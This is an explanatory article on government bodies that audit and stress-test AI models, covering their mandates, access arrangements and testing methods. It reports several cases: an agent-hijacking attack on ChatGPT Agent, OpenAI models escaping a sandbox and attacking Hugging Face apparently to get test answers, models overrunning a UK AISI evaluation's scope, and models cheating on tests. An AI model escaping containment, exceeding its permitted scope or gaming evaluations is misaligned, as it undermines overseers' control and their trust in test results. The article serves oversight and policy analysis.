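# Government units that audit and stress-test AI systems: design, powers and limits

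## What is a government AI security unit, and what is it for?

A government AI security unit is a public body that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, audits the organisations that build and run AI systems, and helps respond when an AI system attacks someone or comes under attack. No country has yet given one body all three jobs and full legal powers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office each do part of the work.

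Governments began to set up these units in 2023, mainly because of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The same model can draft a contract, write software, explain a laboratory procedure and look for security flaws in a computer network, and its developer learns how well it does most of these things only after training it. A handful of companies build frontier models, and in 2023 they also did most of the testing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) noted that nobody outside the companies could verify the results.

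### The three functions

Stress-testing means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. In July 2025 a CAISI team tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and other software on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new software flaws that at first looked useless because the product's other protections blocked them. The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is OpenAI's own account, and the company plainly wanted to show the partnership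 in a good light, but it gives specific details of how badly the product could fail.

Auditing means checking an organisation's claims and practices against a stated standard. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, did this at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI in the agency's inventory in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022, but found that the inventory was incomplete. It also found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support its AI tools, and that the agency had no plan for finding out which skills it lacked. The auditors did not need to attack a model to make these findings. Six months later, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn,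 2026) reported on a further review, which put the number of uses in the hundreds and found that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

Threat response is the least developed of the three, and the best-known recent case shows why it is needed more than how it works. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned down, inside a sandbox (a closed computing environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access). *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, reconstructs what followed. Around 9 July the models began to break out through a previously unknown software flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, the leading public repository of AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI found evidence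 of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, and announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. No federal rule required it to report anything, and the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state law. A unit with a response function would have been the obvious place for Hugging Face to take its evidence while the attacker was still unidentified.

### Evaluations, red-teaming, audits and inspections

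An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It may be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a score, or a study of how much a model helps a novice with a difficult job. In a *red-team exercise*, the tester acts as an attacker and looks for failures that nobody has listed. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats red-teaming as one form of evaluation, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), following the US cybersecurity agency CISA, likewise treats it as part of broader testing. Benchmarks and red-team exercises support different conclusions. A benchmark gives a rate that can be compared between models. A red team that succeeds proves that a vulnerability exists, but one that fails proves little, because a team with more skill or time might have succeeded.

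An *audit* is broader than either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It can include evaluations as well as verification, which in the paper means confirming one particular claim, such as how much computing power a developer used in training. An *inspection* is shorter and narrower. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, has separate offices for the two. In the six months to September 2025, its audit office issued 37 reports, and its office for quick reviews of emerging problems issued 15 (TIGTA, *Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2025). In fields such as nuclear power or food, an inspection usually also includes a visit by officials who have a legal right to enter.

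Writers on AI use the word "audit" inconsistently. *Audit Cards* uses it for any formal, systematic evaluation of a model by an organisation. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for work that relies on deep access to non-public information and examines the company as well as its models. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), drawing on the researcher Jakob Mökander, distinguishes a narrow conception of an audit, which probes a system's outputs, from a broad one, which examines the governance around the system. So an announcement that a model "has passed an audit" might refer to a week of prompting the model or to months of examining the company's files. It is safer to use "audit" only for checks on organisations and "test" for checks on models.

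A tester can examine a model, a product or an organisation. The *model* is the trained system, stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. The *product* is the model plus everything its developer adds to it, such as standing instructions, tools, content filters and account monitoring. The *organisation* is the company or agency that trains, guards and runs the system. CAISI found its flaws in a product, and a test of the model alone would have missed them. The July 2026 escape involved an unreleased model, weakened safeguards, a leaky sandbox and monitoring that failed for more than a week. These were all inside OpenAI, where someone testing only its public products could not have examined them. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one component and drawing conclusions about the whole.

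### How the unit differs from its neighbours

A regulator sets rules and enforces them. The UK government said explicitly that its institute would not be a regulator. Under the government's founding paper, the institute's tests would not certify any system as safe, and the institute would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. A private auditor does some of the same work as a government unit, but usually under contract to the company it examines and with only the access that company grants. A standards body writes the standards that others use to assess systems. A supreme audit institution, such as GAO, audits government. It can examine how a ministry uses AI, and it could audit the unit itself, but it does not ordinarily audit private AI developers.

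These distinctions are less clear in practice. The EU AI Office both evaluates models and enforces rules on the companies that make them. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency, which was testing AI products long before the term "frontier model" was common. Since 2017, NIST has measured and ranked facial-recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily (Brookings, *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, 2025).

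Events in June 2026 blurred the line between testing and regulation much further. Researchers had reported a way around the safety guardrails on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST and CAISI, responded by requiring an export licence for access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not separate out foreign users at short notice, and that the department lifted the controls on 30 June. The government had no licensing regime for AI models at the time. A developer that voluntarily reports a weakness to a testing unit without powers now has to consider how other officials in the same department might act on that information.

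### The case for a public body

To judge whether a model would really help someone build a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard and which published recipes are wrong, and states classify much of that knowledge. The UK government has even written that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters. The need for classified knowledge is a good argument for government testing of weapons-related abilities, but a weaker one for everything else. OpenAI says that breaking ChatGPT Agent took a mixture of ordinary cybersecurity skill and knowledge of machine learning, and companies can hire people with both.

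The more general argument for a government unit is independence. A developer's safety staff work for a company that is racing others to market, and Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure on them to narrow a test or sign it off early to allow a launch. Hiring an outside firm does not fully solve this if the developer chooses the firm. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), complains that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, given the work of CAISI and UK AISI, but the description fits most of the field. A public tester has no sales to protect, but it may still have a stake in the results if its ministry wants the national industry to win. The UK's founding paper presents the institute partly as a way to speed up the adoption of AI in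 Britain, and Brookings defends its American counterpart as a support for US leadership in the technology.

A government also has the authority to bring rival companies together, and the UK paper proposes the institute as a trusted intermediary between firms that competition law and trade secrecy keep from sharing information directly. The government can warn the operators of power grids, bring in the police or the intelligence services, and, if the legislature agrees, demand access or stop a release. Most existing units hold little of this power themselves and get their influence from being close to the people who hold it.

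### The case against

The criticism that UK AISI would repeat work the companies were already doing has not held up well. Critics made it when the UK announced the institute in 2023, and also said the institute would slow innovation, as Eastern Eye recalled in 2026. OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing in 2025, and UK AISI's work on them still led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of those flaws would have been hard for a real attacker to find, because OpenAI had given the testers non-public information and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, but the company still changed its product in response.

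A second objection is that courts and insurers will discipline developers without a new agency, because a company that causes harm pays damages and an insurer that may have to cover those damages insists on precautions. Both mechanisms are real, but they need information that somebody else has to produce. Courts act after the harm, and the standard of care for releasing a frontier model is unsettled, so a judge has little to compare a developer's conduct with. Some insurers, according to Brundage and colleagues, exclude AI-related harm because they cannot price it. Audits would help with both problems, so courts and insurers look more like users of an auditor's findings than replacements for the auditor.

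The argument that existing agencies could do the work is better. GAO and TIGTA needed no AI unit to examine the IRS. When President Trump wanted a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of frontier models, he gave the job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. Each of these bodies has staff, legal powers and habits of secrecy that a new unit would take years to acquire. But GAO and TIGTA can examine government users of AI, not developers, and in July 2026 no federal agency had a right to be told about the OpenAI escape.

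Brundage and colleagues raise a different concern, that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep pace with new models. They also argue that concentrating oversight of AI in any single institution would be unhealthy, and they want private auditors to do most of the work under public supervision. Several of them may have an interest in this arrangement because they work for organisations that might do the auditing, but GAO's findings on the IRS show how quickly a public agency can lose technical staff. The main counter-example is the UK's AI Security Institute, which reports more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year.

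Public testers are not always safe either. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that, according to UK AISI, models from OpenAI and another laboratory had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a routine cyber evaluation that began on 25 July, less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. In both cases the problem was how a dangerous test was handled, and public ownership did not solve it.

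Together, these objections count much more against a state monopoly on testing than against a small public body that holds the classified knowledge, checks the work of others and serves as the point of contact when something goes wrong.

### From the 2023 institutes to mandatory audits

The US Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, and the UK turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into its own institute the same month. Both relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily. An American proposal that year for a rapid response team focused more on emergencies than on routine testing. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That November it published its first pre-deployment evaluation, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Brookings, the institute reported that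 publicly available techniques could get around the model's safeguards.

In 2025 the emphasis moved from safety to security. The UK renamed its institute in February, and the US followed with CAISI. In March, Brookings, an American think tank, wanted Congress to make the US institute permanent but keep its testing voluntary. *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, another American think tank, asked for compulsory third-party audits of advanced systems so that security agencies could understand the threats and verify that the systems were safe. Two weeks later, the center's *The Elite Eight* (2025) claimed support from industry, but none of the organizations it quoted had asked for compulsory audits. Anthropic had asked for stronger federal testing capacity, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) for national security testing to continue,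 and Google for standards developed jointly by government and industry.

By 2026 the demand had reached Congress. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments of frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the House Commission on AI, objected the same day that a purely voluntary scheme "lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), a 269-page bipartisan draft bill released two days later would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and, in exchange, freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan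 bill* (2026) describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

The White House kept to its voluntary approach, finalising its tests of models' hacking ability at the start of August, only weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On 18 September, Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release, so the agency could test whether the models would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills reported two days later that none of the year's earlier federal proposals had reached a floor vote.

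## Which governments already test AI systems, and under what mandate?

Those bills are still pending in Congress, and neither US federal law nor British law requires developers to let the government test a model before release. Both governments test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies. The European Union has written its testing powers into a regulation, and China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer certain AI services to the public. Most other national institutes focus on research and guidance.

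### The United Kingdom

Ministers, rather than Parliament, created the UK AI Security Institute. It remains a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so a later minister could merge, redirect or close it without passing a law. The government renamed and redirected it in February 2025. The institute got a joint team with the Home Office to work on criminal uses of AI, and ministers announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

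The AI Security Institute focuses its tests on risks to national security and public safety. It also researches safeguards, alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) and control (limiting the damage a model could do if alignment fails). It advises policymakers and shares findings with allied governments.

DSIT (2026) states in its annual report for the year to March 2026 that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. That is about one model a month since the institute opened, a respectable rate given that a handful of companies build most of the leading systems. The total does not show how deep each test went, since a week of benchmarks counts the same as months of attacks on one product. A specific number for vulnerabilities comes from a developer, OpenAI, which counted a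 dozen or more reports in 2025.

The main public account of this work, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out in December 2025. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says it is based on two years of testing, covering cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. The institute found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50 per cent of the time on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024, and that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Because performance was changing so fast, these figures for 2025 models soon went out of date.

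The government stated in its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests. That stopped being true in July 2026, when a cyber evaluation overran its scope.

The institute also publishes research and tools that other testers can use. Inspect, its software for running evaluations, is open source, and *Science* has published the institute's study of how conversational AI persuades people. The institute also recently compared the hacking ability of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with that of closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

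### The United States: from AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced its AI Safety Institute two days after President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. Like the British institute, it had no statute of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

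In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which brings in specialists from the defence, energy, homeland security, health and intelligence agencies. A standards agency employs few people who know how to make a nerve agent or attack a power station, so the taskforce lets it borrow specialists who do.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, but the institute remained. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it a new remit. It would serve as industry's main point of contact in government, write voluntary standards, assess American and foreign AI systems, and lead unclassified evaluations of demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it judged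 less capable and less secure than leading American models.

Three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover evaluations before and after release as well as joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic remain partners under renegotiated memoranda.

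Under the agreements, developers often give CAISI versions of a model with some or all of the safeguards removed. When a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn that the safeguards worked on that request, but they may not learn whether the model could help someone who got around them. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which goes beyond CAISI's unclassified role in 2025. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and send comments through TRAINS.

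By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This total is not comparable with the British figure of 30, because DSIT counted models rather than evaluations.

CAISI's public reporting has shrunk as its access has grown. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on what leading models can do. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

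By then the center also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It still belongs to the Commerce Department, but its line of command has become less clear. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to work under the president's science and cyber advisers.

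The center still publishes on methods. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark for the risks that models pose in chemistry, through a partnership with the center (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). On 24 November, NIST opened a draft guide for public comment until 22 February (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "Uplift" is the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a task, compared with what that person could do without it. Outsiders can therefore learn much more about how the American government thinks models should be tested than about the results of its own tests.

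### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a second American channel for testing. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead it, and NIST has only a consulting role. Under the order's text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a model passes through four steps if its developer takes part:

1. **Benchmark.** The agencies maintain a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and they set the threshold above which the later steps apply. They share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.
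2. **Designation.** The director of the NSA decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still under development.
3. **Government access.** The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.
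4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose outside organisations to receive the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days in step 3 come before the trusted partners receive the model. Press accounts often describe them as the period before public release, but the public may have to wait longer.

The NSA can label a model even if its developer declines to hand it over, because companies cannot opt out of the assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind it. This gives the NSA real power over models already on sale, because it can test whatever a customer can use. It has less power over unreleased models, which it can hardly measure unless the developer provides them. Testing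 is therefore voluntary before release, when the government most wants to do it.

The agencies had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework. A White House official told reporters that they had met the 1 August deadline, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials went through the framework with invited companies on 4 August and that those present agreed to the arrangement.

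The White House did not publish the document, so its known contents come from people whom officials briefed. The fullest account, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), says a "covered frontier model" is one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials from several agencies would share the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more relevant to what the public will get but leaves less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

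The framework's largest known gap is its exclusion of open models, although the order refers to "AI models" without distinction. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, which is a practical reason to treat open models differently, but also a reason to test them before release. If the British estimate that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months holds, a hacking ability that the government reviews in a closed model this winter could be available by summer in a downloadable model outside the framework.

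The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were narrow or if the review was too short. The treatment of open models bears out the concern about narrow criteria, but there is not enough public evidence to judge the other two. The service also suggested that Congress consider how the June action against Anthropic affects companies' willingness to cooperate.

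Secrecy makes all of this hard to check. On 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to release the White House framework for testing AI models, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). It was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

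Keeping the benchmark's tasks secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train a model to do well, or badly, on exactly those tasks. The case for keeping the rules for choosing trusted partners secret is much weaker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish the criteria for that status while the benchmark stays classified, which would answer the fairness complaint with little risk to security.

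Since September, a third arrangement has existed alongside CAISI's agreements and the order. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Signatories have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). The pact adds company audits to a system that had dealt almost entirely with models, but it does not make any government body the auditor.

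### The European Union

The European Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024 and placed it in its digital policy department, DG CONNECT. The Office has no legal identity separate from the Commission. Its powers come from the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024. The Act makes the Commission the sole supervisor of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, a role it carries out through the Office.

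The Act places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold regulators can check without testing the model. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

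European law therefore puts most of the testing on the developer. Companies that sign the code of practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in July 2025, send the Office a report on each covered model when they put it on the market. The Office can run its own evaluation if a company's information is not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or to the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the work. Europe has no equivalent of the American 30 days, and a model can go on sale there before any official has tested it.

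Because the EU AI Office also enforces the rules, its evaluations can lead to fines. A developer that shows UK AISI a weakness risks embarrassment and perhaps a delay, whereas the same disclosure to the Office could become evidence against the company. Developers are therefore likely to give the Office more guarded answers, but it does not depend on their goodwill for access, and they cannot withdraw simply because they find its questions inconvenient.

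### Other national bodies

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The institute publishes guides to evaluation and red-teaming and has no regulatory powers. South Korea launched its own institute in November 2024 within a state-funded electronics research institute, and the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives it a legal basis.

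In 2024, Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada's institute dates from November 2024 and is part of the federal industry department, though some of its research goes through the research organisation CIFAR. It shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American center.

India announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners under the electronics and IT ministry. Australia announced an institute in its industry department in November 2025 and planned to open it early in 2026.

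China has no single state institute of this kind. Universities and research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, largely to represent Chinese work abroad. Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required security assessments of generative AI services that could influence public opinion. These assessments deal heavily with forbidden content, including political content, so they only partly overlap with what UK AISI or CAISI test for. They show that a government can require checks before release across a large AI industry.

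### The international network

In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. They dropped the word "safety" from the name, as the UK and the US had already done with their own bodies.

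The network has no authority over developers. Its most practical work has been joint testing, in which several institutes run the same evaluation and compare results. One exercise tested how models behave in different languages, and a later one tested AI agents. These exercises are useful partly because they reveal differences in how the institutes test. Two competent teams can get different scores from the same model if they phrase the tasks differently or give the model different tools.

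Joint work on unreleased models is harder because each institute depends on its own agreements with developers. Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner under the American framework, so a close ally such as the UK may still have to negotiate early access with each company.

### How the arrangements compare

| Body or scheme | Legal basis | Type of access | Voluntary or binding | What it publishes |
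|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Ministerial decision, 2023 | Frontier models, under agreements with developers | Voluntary | Trends report, research papers, Inspect software |
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | Commerce Department decision and agreements with developers | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | Voluntary | Methods and draft guidance; capability reports stopped in 2026 |
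| Executive Order 14409 framework | Presidential order, June 2026 | Covered closed models, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | Access voluntary; NSA designation needs no consent | The order only; benchmark classified, framework unpublished |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, 2024, and the AI Act | Developers' documents; model or source code on request | Binding | Guidelines and code of practice |
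| Japan, Singapore, Canada, India, Australia | Government decisions | Mainly research and joint testing | Voluntary | Guides and research |
| South Korea | Government decision, 2024; AI Basic Act | Mainly research and joint testing | Institute's testing voluntary; the Act binding on companies | Guides and research |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Rules on generative AI, 2023 | Security assessment before public launch | Binding | Rules and lists of registered services |

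## How does a unit stress-test an AI model?

In the spring of 2026, UK AISI tested how well GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, could break into computer networks. The institute chose a threat, got access from the developer, built tasks, drew the best performance it could from the model and examined the safeguards. OpenAI then changed the safeguards. Only the last stage, checking those changes, went wrong. Testers' choices can also reverse the ranking of two models, as happened a few months later with GPT-6 Astra.

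### Choosing the threat

Testers need a threat model because "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. A threat model describes an attacker, the harm that attacker wants to cause and the obstacle that currently prevents it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, gives examples. For biological weapons, it treats a novice working with a known pathogen separately from an expert designing a new one. OpenAI believes that the novice mainly lacks practical laboratory skill, especially the ability to work out why an experiment failed, so its tests for that case measure troubleshooting. If OpenAI is wrong about the obstacle, even a flawless test will measure the wrong thing. A government tester's classified knowledge helps most in identifying the right obstacle.

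The threat also determines which kind of test to use. A capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, and a propensity test measures whether it does so without being told to. A safeguard test measures how hard a user must work to get forbidden help. In an uplift study, testers compare people who have the model with people who do not. Testers usually want the safeguards off when they measure capability and on when they measure how well the product resists misuse. A high capability score with the safeguards off therefore does not show that the public can use that capability.

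### Agreeing access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort testers' access to a model into three levels. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and sees the answers, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave each possible next word, and may let the tester retrain the model on new examples. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents.

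Developers call a version of a model with reduced safeguards "helpful-only". It does not fit neatly into the three levels, because testers can use it through an ordinary interface without seeing the model's internals.

RUSI's access-risk matrix rates how much each type of access would help an attacker. "High" means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably but is not the main route.

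| Access | What it helps a tester find | Risk of model theft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use (black-box) | Failures that any user could meet | Medium: answers to many queries can train an imitation |
| Version without safeguards | What someone who got past the safeguards could do | No separate rating; medium if the tester can only send queries |
| Partial internals or retraining (grey-box) | Abilities that prompting alone misses; weak points in the safeguards | Medium for queries and retraining; high for reading internals |
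| Weights and internal documents (white-box) | Causes of behaviour inside the model; errors in the developer's own assessment | High: whoever copies the weights has the model |

Ordinary use is rated a medium risk, but a government tester adds little to that risk because any paying customer can also send queries. Access to a version without safeguards is more worrying. A thief who stole a tester's login would not get the weights, but could put dangerous requests to a model that seldom refuses. RUSI considers permission to alter the weights the riskiest type of access. Its rating in the matrix is medium for theft, but high for tampering, for removing safeguards and for access that continues after it should have ended.

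These ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project, which covered private evaluators of closed models but not government testers. A government unit may have vetted staff and secure buildings, but foreign intelligence services have more reason to target it. In the report's closest real case, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network.

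The recommended precautions are ordinary security practice. Testers examine the weights in an environment that blocks copying, they and the developer both keep logs of each session, and logins expire automatically. A unit that works inside a developer's environment may also reveal its questions to the developer, and some of those may draw on classified knowledge.

Time matters as much as depth of access. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days to test Astra, and on only two of them did it have fast access to a version whose chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) it could read. UK AISI also lacked the time to finish testing whether people could reliably monitor Astra when it worked as an agent. On long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. Under a voluntary agreement, a unit can ask for more time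 and better data but cannot insist on them.

### Building the tasks

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the model passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average, against 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4. Narrow tasks are quick to run and easy to mark, but a real intruder has to link many steps together, so the institute also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, models a 32-step intrusion into a company. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts.

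Digital Today reports that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones by hand. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish one of the narrow tasks, which might take an expert 12 hours. No model completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control systems.

The AI Security Institute also compares models' scores in chemistry and biology with those of PhD-level experts. In a virology troubleshooting test that OpenAI uses, 36 specialists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.8%. This is strong evidence that Astra can answer difficult written questions, but weaker evidence that it could help a novice in a laboratory.

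A test can accidentally reveal its answers. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to pick out which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some interim versions inferred that only one was correct because the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true". OpenAI has since decided to retire the test. Models may also remember answers from their training. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspects that exposure to old flaws inflated the score, so it built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

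Tasks also become too easy as models improve. In December 2026 the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, on a range (a simulated company network) called Zero Energy. Its designers had put the network through a security review and had planted no way in. Both Astra models still solved it, with their cyber safeguards disabled. In the spring, GPT-5.5 had solved a range with a planted route only one time in five.

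### Inspect, the shared test framework

Since April 2024, UK AISI has shared Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the tasks, the solver gives each task to the model along with any tools the model may use, and the scorer grades the result, sometimes using another model. Because the parts are separate, another institute can run the same tasks on a different model, or vary only the tools and see how much the score changes.

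The institute's Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit isolates agents during a test, and its Inspect Scout searches the transcripts afterwards, so testers can find out whether a model solved a task, cheated or gave up because a tool broke. Dozens of ready-made evaluations are also public, but a unit still has to keep its most sensitive tasks private.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. To bring out abilities, a process called elicitation, testers try different prompts, connect the model to software tools, let it run for longer and give it several attempts. OpenAI describes its own capability results as a lower bound, because someone with a better set-up might get more from the model.

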